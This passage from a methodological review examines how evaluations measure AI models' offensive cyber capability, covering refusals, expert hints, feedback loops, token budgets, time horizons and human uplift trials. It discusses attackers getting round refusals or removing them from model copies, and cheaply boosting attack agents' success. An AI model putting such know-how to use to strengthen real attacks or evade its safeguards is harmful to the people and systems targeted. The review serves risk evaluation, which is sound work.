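Suppose one model refuses half of its tasks and succeeds in 80% of the rest, while another attempts every task and succeeds in 40%. Both score 40%. But someone who got round the first model's refusals, or removed them from a copy of the model, might have a much more capable assistant than the score suggests.

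In *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues tested six models in August 2024, sending each request ten times. Reviewers recorded whether the model had complied and used separate criteria to assess what it had produced. For malicious code, those criteria covered which features the code included rather than whether it worked.

Even when evaluators count refusals separately, a model's success rate can still mislead, because models may refuse some kinds of task more than others. If a model declines the hardest requests, its success rate on the rest will overstate its ability across the whole set. Evaluators have to rerun the declined tasks with the safeguards off to find out what the model can do on them.

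In their evaluation of Nova Premier, Krishna and colleagues describe six CTF attempts in detail. The model solved one. In the other five it set out a plausible approach but stopped before finishing, and in one of those five a content filter had intervened. The researchers suggest that caution, rather than lack of skill, may also explain some of the other four. That could be right, but a model that didn't know how to finish would stop in the same place. If they are right, the unchanged CTF score partly measures the safeguards and is poor evidence of what the model could do without them.

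METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the same evaluation, on automated AI research. It noted that filters had been active during some simulated scenarios and recommended repeating certain tests without them. Repeating the CTFs without filters would have helped too.

A biology test in the Nova Premier evaluation counted refusals separately from the accuracy of answers. The model refused 17% of 120 questions outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. Experts gave the direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy. Scoring the refused and deflected questions as zero would have lowered the average to about 5.7, which would have suggested that the model's knowledge was mediocre.

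Refusals probably had little effect on the experiments with hints. Happe and colleagues noticed no filtering, although their prompts told the models to attack a computer system.

### Whose knowledge a hint contains

Anyone can read a CVE description for free, so a test that gives one to the model fairly reflects the information many real attackers have. But a real attacker must also work out which published flaw the target has, and in Fang and colleagues' test the researchers had already done this. Their estimate of $8.80 per successful attack, compared with an assumed $25 for a human expert, leaves out the cost of that work.

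The hints for the Linux machines assume that someone has already picked the right item from a checklist. A tester with a checklist goes through it item by item, and most items don't apply. Happe and colleagues supplied only the item that did, which saved time and money in the experiment but also removed most of the work of using a checklist. A novice with the full list would have to try many wrong hints, each of which could take dozens of steps, and know when to give up on one.

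They also tested hints that didn't require an expert. A standard scanning program examined the machine, and a model turned its output into three suggestions. With these hints, GPT-4-Turbo solved five machines instead of four, and GPT-3.5-Turbo solved three instead of two. When GPT-4-Turbo wrote the suggestions and GPT-3.5-Turbo acted on them, the pair solved five. These gains are smaller than those from the researchers' own hints, but closer to what a beginner could get by running the same software.

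Under Amazon's threshold, a model has dangerous cyber ability if it would enable non-experts to find and exploit valuable flaws beyond what public tools allow. But experts ran the practical trials of Nova 2.0 Lite. They first let the model work alone, then added context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. This is a reasonable way to rule out a danger, since a model that fails with an expert's help will probably fail with a novice's. If the model succeeds only after experts add context, though, that shows what it can do for someone who knows which context to add.

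A test that uses an expert's hints therefore measures how much the model helps an expert, and even that help may be small. With hints, the human professional in Happe and colleagues' study solved 11 machines and GPT-4-Turbo solved at most 10. A person who knew enough to write the hints might have saved some time by using the model but solved few extra machines.

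## Feedback loops, repeated attempts and tools, 2024 to 2026

The agents in the experiments with hints could run a command, read the result and try something else. Their scores therefore reflect what they learned along the way as well as what they knew at the start. Having several tries also helps, even if a model learns nothing between them. To measure what feedback adds, researchers have to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries.

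### What the model gets back

In a feedback loop, the model produces code or a command, a person or program runs it and returns the result, and the model revises its output. The cycle repeats until an attempt succeeds, the budget runs out or the model stops producing new attempts.

What the model gets back determines which level of success the loop can improve.

| What the feedback reveals | What it can improve | What it can miss |
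|---|---|---|
| A syntax error | Syntactic validity | Valid code that crashes or does the wrong thing |
| A runtime error | Functional success, by removing crashes | Code that finishes normally but does the wrong thing |
| The state of the environment | Functional success, especially on tasks with several steps | Facts the model didn't look for |
| Whether the goal was met | Functional success, or operational success if the target is realistic and defended | The reason for a failure |

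If a script copies the wrong file without raising an error, the first two kinds of feedback won't reveal the mistake, but a list of the files in the destination folder would.

An undefended test machine gives no sign that an action would have set off an alarm on a defended one, so the model has no reason to avoid that action.

### Fresh attempts at the same cost

A model should succeed more often with five tries than with one, even if the feedback between them is useless. A fair test of a feedback loop therefore needs a control in which the same model makes repeated attempts, each starting from the original request with no record of the others. Together, these attempts should use as much compute as the loop.

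The usual measure for such attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p, the one-shot success rate, is 0.2. All five attempts fail with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so pass@5 is about 67%. Now suppose a feedback loop with five turns on the same task succeeds 60% of the time. That is triple the one-shot rate but still lower than the rate for five fresh attempts. Anyone who sees only the 20% and 60% figures will credit the feedback with a gain that repeated attempts alone would have exceeded.

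Researchers often make more than k attempts and calculate pass@k from all of them. With n attempts, of which c succeeded, the formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 of 12 attempts at a task succeeded, pass@5 is about 84%, the chance that five attempts drawn from the twelve include at least one of the three.

Both formulas apply to one task at a time, and applying the first to an average over many tasks can be badly wrong. If a model always solves one task in five and never solves the others, its average success rate stays at 20% however often it tries. Real results lie between that case and the formula's prediction. The team of GPT-4 agents that exploited 18% of a set of flaws in a single try reached 42% in five tries, whereas the first formula, applied to the 18% average, predicts 63%. Researchers therefore have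 to run the fresh attempts, or at least know the success rate on each task.

Comparing feedback loops with fresh attempts at the same cost also requires care, because a turn in a loop can use more tokens than a fresh attempt. The model usually rereads the record of its earlier turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to that record, a model that rereads all of it processes about 15,000 tokens over five turns, compared with 5,000 for five fresh attempts.

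Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, applied this control to Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ordinary Python programming problems. When a program failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The researchers counted every program the loop produced and compared the loop's pass rate with that of the same number of programs written from scratch. They found the same overall trends when they counted tokens instead of programs.

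The gains from repair were often small, and could disappear depending on how the loop divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, for up to 20 programs in total. Its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 programs written from scratch. When it wrote only two programs and made up to ten repairs of each, for up to 22 in total, the ratio fell to 0.97. More varied first attempts make it more likely that one is nearly right, while ten repairs of a bad idea may all fail. Gains were larger on the most difficult problems, where repair improved GPT-3.5's performance by up to 34%.

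The researchers suspected that the models were poor at explaining their own mistakes. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, the loop beat fresh attempts at every budget. In a small trial, replacing GPT-4's explanations with ones written by human programmers raised the share of repairs that passed the tests from 33.3% to 52.6%. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so these figures are out of date, but feedback loops still need to be compared with fresh attempts.

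The control also shows when feedback is necessary. If a task depends on a fact that the model can learn only by looking, such as the name of a file on the target, then p is close to zero and independent attempts are nearly useless. At p = 0.001, five of them succeed about 0.5% of the time. A loop that shows the model the file name can do far better with the same number of attempts. Feedback is therefore more likely to beat repeated attempts when it describes the environment than when it reports an error in code the model could have written correctly without it.

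### When an attacker can't just try again

Pass@k describes what an attacker can achieve only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. In a CTF, the flag confirms success. Without such a check, an attacker with five results, each with a 20% chance of working, has to pick one blindly, and the chance that it works is still 20%.

Many real attacks have an obvious sign of success, such as access to a forbidden account, but defenders can make such signs less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues' system generates fake files and decoy passwords that are meant to look real, so an attacker may stop after finding them, mistakenly believing the attack has worked.

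Repetition also requires a target that stays the same. Someone analysing a downloaded program can always start again on a new copy. But a login page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a crashed service may stay down. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) calls targets that keep the effects of earlier actions "stateful". It sets k, the number of attempts, to 1 for these targets because the attacker can't restore the starting conditions.

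A failed attempt can also alert a defender. If each failure in the earlier example (p = 0.2) has a 30% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, an attacker with five attempts succeeds about 43% of the time instead of 67%. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker would succeed only about 45% of the time, because an alarm would usually come first. The 30% is invented, and measuring the real rate would require a test with defenders.

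These limits apply to loops too, since every turn that acts on the target can change it or raise an alarm. A loop that needs three actions may be more useful to an attacker than fresh attempts that need thirty, even if both score the same on an undefended machine. To see the difference, evaluators would have to count actions against the target as well as tokens.

### What less than $36 of computing can add

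Wei and colleagues used the distinction between resettable and stateful targets to study how far an attacker could improve an agent without expert help or a stronger model. Most tests measure an agent once, as its developers set it up, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can keep working on it.

The study used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in an existing scaffold for CTFs. It compared five ways an attacker could improve this system, three of which use computing power during the attack. The attacker can start more fresh runs, allow more rounds of action within each run, or have the model read a failed run and rewrite the instructions for the next one. Before the attack, they can also train the model on its own successful runs or let it search for a better workflow, the sequence of planning and tool use that the scaffold imposes.

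An agent therefore works inside two loops. In the inner loop, it acts and reads the results, up to a limit that was normally 20 rounds. In the outer loop, the whole run starts again. Each run counts as one attempt in pass@k, regardless of how many rounds it contains.

The main test used 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. In a single run of 20 rounds, the unimproved agent solved 58% of them on average. The researchers then allowed each kind of improvement eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, at an estimated cost of less than $36. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline. Taken as a relative increase, that is a rise from 58% to more than 81%, or about eight more puzzles.

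Much of this gain comes from counting differently. The baseline is the average result of one run, while the improved figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several runs solves it. An attacker who can restart a puzzle does benefit from repeated runs, but the gain doesn't show that the agent learned anything.

Rewriting the instructions is a better test of feedback, because the researchers compared it with fresh runs that used the same amount of computing. It solved more puzzles than the fresh runs and was the most effective of the five improvements at that amount of computing. Each rewrite took only one extra request to the model. There were 36 puzzles, so each one changes the score by almost three percentage points. The attempts also depend on each other, so the researchers couldn't smooth the result with the formula for fresh attempts. The comparison is still good evidence that an agent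 can learn something from its own failures without a person explaining them.

More rounds and more fresh runs also helped, but each addition helped less than the last. The agent sometimes kept repeating the same command within a run, and more rounds did little to fix this. Long runs could exceed the amount of text the model could hold at once.

The training results show why a single-run score can mislead. The researchers trained the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of practice puzzles. After five passes through these runs, it did better than the original model on unseen puzzles for every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, its single-run score on the practice puzzles was higher, but its solutions had become more alike, and with ten attempts it did worse than the five-pass version.

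The 40% figure applies to puzzles that an attacker can restart. Against a target that allows only one try, an attacker must rely mainly on improvements made beforehand, which need practice material and far more computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate assessments for the two kinds of target. They also ask evaluators to keep raising the number of runs and rounds until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped.

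### Models that can't use the feedback

Qwen2.5-Coder also comes in much smaller sizes, and feedback often helps these very little. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The models wrote malicious code for an easier and a harder task, each in Python and in Lua, a less common programming language. The researchers ran the code in a sandbox and usually reported pass@5.

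The formulation of the task mattered more than the prompting technique. On the easier task, the largest model's pass@5 in Python was 72.2% with the basic formulation and 99.8% when the researchers supplied the algorithm. In Lua, the same change raised it from 30.0% to 91.1%. Adding worked examples to the basic formulation instead raised its Python score to 100% but lowered its Lua score to zero. For the second-largest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, supplying the algorithm lowered the score on the easier Python task from 81.2% to 20.0%. A person who supplies the algorithm has already done part of the work, as with the detailed descriptions in the PowerShell study.

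The researchers also returned execution results to the models for up to ten rounds. The largest model's success rate rose steadily in Python. The smaller models improved only slightly in Python and hardly at all in Lua.

The steady rise does not by itself show that feedback helped. The success rate is cumulative, counting a task as solved from the first success onwards, so it can't fall, and fresh attempts would also have raised it. Without any feedback, the largest model's pass rate in Lua on the easier task with the basic formulation was 6% for one attempt and 30% for five. Isolating the effect of feedback requires comparing the gain over ten rounds with the gain from ten fresh attempts.

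Extra turns without new information did not reliably improve results. When the researchers gave the largest model the algorithm in stages, its first-attempt success on the easier Lua task rose from 36% to 71%. Such gains rarely held when models had five attempts, and in some settings the staged version did worse. The heavily trained model in Wei and colleagues' study similarly did better on the first attempt but worse when it had many.

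In a further test, software forced the models to follow the grammar of the programming language. This should leave few syntax errors, but fewer of the programs worked, and the drop was largest for the most capable models. Measuring only the parse rate would therefore have made the constraint look helpful.

### Better tools

Agents also depend on their tools. Most scaffolds let the model type commands as a person would. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked poorly for attacks that span many computers. Existing systems pursued irrelevant tasks, made mistakes on relevant ones and filled the model's limited memory with the output of old commands. With the best of these systems, the models completed only 1% to 30% of the steps in the researchers' reference solutions.

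In Incalmo, a system developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, the language model chooses among five high-level tasks, such as scanning a network, and programs written by specialists translate each choice into commands. Other programs record what the agent has found and which computers it controls, and the model can query them. The feedback is therefore shorter and concerns the plan rather than the details of a command.

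Anthropic reported that in an early test with six models, attacks using Incalmo succeeded completely on five of ten simulated networks and partially on four. The networks had between 25 and 50 computers each. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and only one extracted a single file.

The later version of the study extended the comparison to 40 networks and used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, for Incalmo and the command-line systems. Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and the best command-line system on 3. Each had five runs of up to 75 minutes per network, so Incalmo's lead doesn't come from extra attempts. The criterion for success was generous, requiring a system to reach only one important computer or file in one of the five runs. Incalmo obtained everything of value on 9 networks and succeeded in all five runs on 28.

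The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the high-level tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though they still had 19 ready-made smaller actions to choose from. The models succeeded on one to five fewer networks without direct access to the programs that kept track of the attack. Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, compared with two for larger models that typed their own commands.

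The interface made more difference than size for these models, and a test with a plain command line would have missed almost all of this ability. But Incalmo also does work that the command-line systems left to the model. When the researchers replaced all five specialist programs with versions driven by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system succeeded on none of three networks. The score of 37 therefore measures a model combined with software that contains a good deal of human expertise.

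The result is therefore evidence of what someone could do with both the model and the software. An attacker without the software would first have to build or obtain it. Anthropic noted that some of the tools had been designed with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would need new ones. The attacks used only known flaws, and no defender was present.

Newer models may need less of this help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. That network differs from Incalmo's, so the two results don't show how much the interface still adds.

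### Written procedures

If expert knowledge helps agents when it is built into software, it might also help as text. Many agents can now load "skills", which are folders of written instructions for particular kinds of task. On SkillsBench, a general benchmark, carefully written skills raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average but lowered them on 16 of 84 tasks.

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, looked for the same effect in security. They reanalysed an experiment in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 CTFs three times with each of four amounts of written guidance, for 180 runs. The tools were the same throughout and returned their results in a strict, structured format instead of loose text.

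| Guidance | Length in tokens | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 591 | 35 of 45 (77.8%) |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
| Procedures written for each type of flaw | 17,253 | 38 of 45 (84.4%) |
| All of these, with extra navigation notes | 36,001 | 39 of 45 (86.7%) |

The first and last rows differ by four runs, or 8.9 percentage points, and by a factor of about 61 in the amount of text. The difference in runs is not statistically significant, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That range includes both no gain and the average gain in SkillsBench. The interval treats the 45 runs as independent, but they cover only 15 puzzles, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

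Chacko and colleagues explain the small difference with their feedback-bandwidth hypothesis. They propose that skills, which are written procedures, help an agent avoid or correct mistakes, but that the agent can learn the same things from tools that return quick, consistent and precise results. Skills should therefore help most where feedback is slow or vague. The SkillsBench results are consistent with this, since gains were largest in healthcare (51.9 points) and smallest in software engineering (4.5), where an agent can usually run and test a program immediately.

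The explanation is plausible but untested, because every run in the experiment had good tools. A proper test would measure how much the same written guidance helps when the agent receives structured feedback and when it receives raw command output. If the hypothesis is right, the guidance should help more with raw output. The researchers also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that the agent already succeeded in 77.8% of runs without guidance, so there was little room for improvement. Harder puzzles would help distinguish the two explanations.

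Extra text can also hurt an agent's performance. On one part of the experiment, the agent succeeded in two of three runs with the written procedures, but in only one of three when lessons from earlier attempts were added. In the records of those runs, a lesson from a different kind of puzzle appears to have led it to an unsuitable method. Three runs are too few to establish an effect, but *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a study of agents on general computer tasks, describes similar failures, in which agents follow a procedure too rigidly or apply it in the wrong situation.

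This negative result is compatible with the Incalmo findings. Singer and colleagues started with an interface with which the model almost always failed, then changed the actions it could take and the results it got back. Chacko and colleagues added advice for an agent whose tools already worked well. Written procedures, like hints in prompts, help most when a model lacks the information and can't get it quickly.

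### Token budgets

Every loop has a limited token budget, and the size of that budget affects the score. Until late 2025 a larger budget seldom made much difference, because agents lost track of what they were doing or got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular ran some of their private tests with much larger budgets than usual and found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the typical number of tokens.

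The success rates AISI measured rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. Raising the budget from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helped roughly as much as raising it from 1 to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. This doesn't by itself show that one long run is better than five fresh runs of 10 million tokens, which would use about as many tokens in total.

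These budgets are affordable. A run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If two out of ten $10 runs succeed, the cost per success is $50. This figure is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. An attacker who wants to save money would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which isn't necessarily the one with the highest success rate.

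Longer attacks show the same pattern. When AISI tested seven models on its simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget required no particular skill from the person running the agent. Wei and colleagues advise evaluators to continue until the score stops rising, but that may not happen within a budget they can afford.

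*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, increased the time limit for Anthropic's Mythos 5 from two hours to sixteen. The model then solved 47 of the 49 first-tier tasks, up from 42. The extra time mostly let it finish building and running attacks rather than find new ones. Some sound attacks still needed more computation than sixteen hours allowed.

### Time horizons

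Budgets also affect the most widely quoted measure of progress, the time horizon. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of many tasks. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate, which usually falls as tasks get longer, and find the point where it crosses 50%. A horizon of three hours means that the model would solve about half of similar tasks that take an expert three hours, however long the model itself takes.

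Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, applied this method to offensive security with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a time horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, with a budget of two million tokens. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

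The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget increased from two million to ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals about ten months of progress between models. Someone who compared a new model at the larger budget with an old one at the smaller budget could easily mistake the effect of the extra tokens for a better model.

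The rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours may partly come from repetition. According to the summary, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so those tasks got a second attempt as well as a larger budget. On a task with a 50% success rate, a second attempt at the old budget would already raise the chance of success to 75%. The rise is large enough that the larger budget probably accounts for a good part of it, but the exact share is unknown without rerunning the same failures with the old budget of two million tokens.

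Differences in method matter even more when comparing studies. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) looks back at a June 2025 estimate that put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes. Going from 6 minutes to 3.1 hours takes about five doublings, and the models in the Lyptus study came out only about eight months later. That would mean a doubling about every seven weeks, much faster than the trend in either study. Peters lists single-shot evaluation among the limitations of the earlier work, so part of the apparent jump probably comes from how the models were tested.

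AISI deals with this by fixing the token budget at 2.5 million per task on its set of shorter security tests. It also uses a stricter horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes by this measure. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

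AISI says that the cap understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap to make results comparable, and because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, the tests are close to the limit of what they can measure. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and also solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the cap.

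A fixed token cap is a sensible way to compare models because each gets the same budget. It is less suitable for estimating what attackers can do, since they face no such cap. The cap may also hide some of the growth in ability. AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the gap between old and new models is probably wider at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator interested in attackers would need success rates at several budgets and the cost of each.

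## Trials with people, 2024 to early 2026

Token budgets and time horizons describe what a model can do by itself. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people working with a model to people working without one. Between 2024 and early 2026, a few teams ran such experiments on offensive security. They were small, and their results depend heavily on who took part and what the researchers counted as progress.

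### Who gets the model

The easiest comparison is between people who already use a model and people who don't. The NeuroGrid security competition made this possible by registering teams as either human-only or AI-agent teams, in which people supervised an agent. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), about 73% of the 120 AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. With that many teams, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

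It still doesn't measure uplift, because the teams chose their own category. People who can connect an agent to a competition platform probably know more about computing than the average entrant and may be less likely to give up after an hour. The same problem affects the comparison by skill. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across all participants, but 1.69 times among the top 5%, which could mean that models help weaker teams more. But the human-only category may also have had more casual entrants, who would lower its overall average without affecting its best teams.

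Random assignment avoids this problem. When researchers randomly choose who gets the model, the groups differ in skill, patience and free time only by chance, and the researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

In an early trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) asked 62 Meta employees to break into practice machines. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone first worked for an hour with search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different machine of similar difficulty, with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 model in a chat window. The researchers counted how many phases of an attack each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining administrator privileges.

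The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model and spent about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer, though they were slightly faster, and one said the AI was "as bad as I am" at the machines. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished every phase of either challenge.

Testing the same people twice is a good way to control for differences in skill. But everyone had the model in the second hour, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of going second. Participants could reuse techniques from the first hour, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues also note that the second hour sometimes ran into scheduled meetings, and that some participants were reluctant to interrupt the model's answers, which would make it look less helpful. The net effect is unknown. If half of the participants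 had started with the model, the benefit of practice would have been about equal with and without it.

### The comparison group, the tiers and the outcomes

Participants without a model should have all the other tools they would normally use. Vaccaro and colleagues include search engines and documentation among these tools, because removing them would artificially weaken the unaided group and inflate the uplift.

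Researchers also need to separate participants by skill level, since an average over novices and experts can hide a gain in one group. They need to check the labels too, because the "novices" in Meta's study were technical employees of a software company and were probably closer to the RAND trial's technical participants than to its novices.

The main outcome should be fixed before the trial begins. A trial with three attack exercises, two skill tiers and two outcomes, such as completion and speed, produces 12 comparisons. If the model had no effect at all and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would still come out significant at the usual 5% level is

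1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

Researchers who choose their main result after collecting the data could therefore find an effect to report almost half the time. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which they record their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to hold these records in a secure registry, because a detailed plan for a trial of harmful tasks may contain sensitive methods.

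Another remedy is to require stronger evidence for each comparison. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.4%. Vaccaro and colleagues advise against relying on such a strict correction in safety research, where missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

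Few earlier studies came close to these standards. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, and only one of them, Meta's, is about cybersecurity. Four of the nine give no sample size, and only one of the nine has public data.

### People alone, the model alone, and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition, the model alone, which shows whether people add anything to what it can do by itself. To compare all three conditions, they define a synergy ratio,

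S = (performance of people with the model) / (the better of people alone and the model alone).

A value above 1 means that people and the model do better together than either does alone. Cases A and B in the table are invented. Case B is the example from the first section, and case A has the same uplift but a weaker model.

| | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
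|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 24% | 10% | 30% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Case B | 24% | 40% | 30% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

In case A, success depends on the person and the model working together, so a more knowledgeable user might benefit more. In case B, people hold the model back, perhaps because they misunderstand its advice or stop too soon, and an attacker would do better to give the model the whole task. A trial with only the two human groups would find an uplift of 1.25 in both cases and could not distinguish them.

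Cybersecurity studies that test all three conditions together are hard to find. Wan and colleagues also tested Llama 3 without human help, but on a different target, where all its attempts to exploit a flaw failed. RAND tested models alone on its own exercises only after the human trial, using newer models running as agents. AISI's December 2026 test had no human participants, although Help Net Security reports that AISI thought a person steering the agent could improve the results.

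### Finishing an attack

The RAND trial did use random assignment. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half the participants had AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rest had none. According to Sperisen and colleagues, participants had eight hours to work on the challenges, and those with AI used the models as chatbots.

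On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues found that the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. On the two harder chains, almost nobody finished, with or without a model.

The failures on the harder chains limit how large the uplift could be, because uplift in percentage points can't exceed the completion rate of the people who had a model. If nobody in a group of 40 finishes a chain, the true completion rate is unlikely to be above about 7%, so the uplift is unlikely to be above about 7 percentage points. But when nobody finishes, the completion rate can't show whether the model helped people get further along the chain. And even a completion rate of a few percent could matter if thousands of people tried.

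Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences weren't statistically significant either. They are also harder to interpret than the completion rates, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not necessarily the people who finish. If the model helps some slower novices finish, it adds slow times to the AI group, and the speed comparison understates how much the model helped.

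Aguirre and colleagues call the novices' gain on the opening questions "onboarding" uplift, to distinguish it from steady improvement throughout the attack. Early help leads to more completed attacks only if people can manage the remaining steps, so the same help could matter on an easy attack chain and make no difference on a hard one. The researchers recommend that future measurements concentrate on bottlenecks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

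Refusals also reduced the help people received. Half of the AI group had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people, or about a fifth of the whole group, needed three or more follow-up requests.

### Getting further without finishing

A trial can also count the steps people complete. This uses more of the data than a completion rate, which treats someone who gives up at the start the same as someone who fails at the last step.

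In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues counted the steps that 38 novices completed in 101 attempts at eight small attack tasks. The researchers considered the tasks realistic for an attacker with little skill, and experts checked that each step was feasible. Some novices worked with code that language models from mid-2025 had written, and others had only the internet. Those with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The gain is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain.

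A second analysis estimated the effect separately for each task and then combined the eight estimates. It used the common-language effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the code gets further than a randomly chosen person without it. If the code makes no difference, this probability is 0.5. The combined estimate was 0.59, which was not statistically significant because its interval, 0.46 to 0.72, includes 0.5.

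The two analyses conflict less than they appear to. The eight tasks averaged fewer than 13 attempts each, divided between people with and without the code, so the estimates for individual tasks are very uncertain. Che and colleagues attribute the non-significant result to the small number of tasks. The estimates from both analyses favour the code, and people with it completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. Together, these results are moderate evidence that the code helped on these tasks and weaker evidence that it would help on others.

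The weakest performers seemed to gain the most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. If that ranking came from their unaided results, some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because people who score low on one set of tasks have often been unlucky as well as less skilled, and tend to do better on the next.

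A model can help people complete more steps of an attack without helping more of them finish it. Suppose an attack has five steps and nobody completes the fourth without a model. A model that takes the average person from one completed step to two adds a full step but no completed attacks. Another model helps only at the fourth step, where it enables a quarter of people to complete the last two steps. This raises the average by only half a step but the completion rate by 25 percentage points. The value of 0.88 extra steps therefore depends on which steps they were.

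The trials also differed in the kind of help people received. Participants in the RAND trial had to think of questions, interpret the replies and deal with refusals. Che and colleagues gave people code, and the models rarely refused when the researchers tested them on the same tasks. Their result is closer to measuring how much a model's code helps someone who already has it. RAND's result also reflects the difficulty of getting useful help from a chatbot, since a novice who could benefit from finished code may not know how to ask for it.

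### How large an effect these trials could detect

The RAND trial's 157 participants were divided by skill as well as by access to AI. Suppose that the tiers were about equal, so that each of the four groups had roughly 40 people, and that about half of the people completed the easiest chain. These are assumptions made for the calculation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups then extends on each side of the estimate by

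1.96 × √(0.25/40 + 0.25/40) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

For novices, an estimate of 18 points would have an interval from about −4 to 40, which is compatible with either no help or a very large improvement. For technical participants, the interval around the 5-point estimate would run from about −17 to 27.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is weaker still. The two uplift estimates differ by 13 points, but the interval around that difference would extend about 31 points on each side, because it combines the uncertainty of all four groups. Aguirre and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

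Statistical power is the probability that a trial finds a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists. With 40 people per group and a true effect of 18 points, the power is only about 37%. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need, again assuming completion rates near 50%.

| True uplift | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
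| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,590 |
| 10 points | 390 | 640 |
| 18 points | 120 | 190 |
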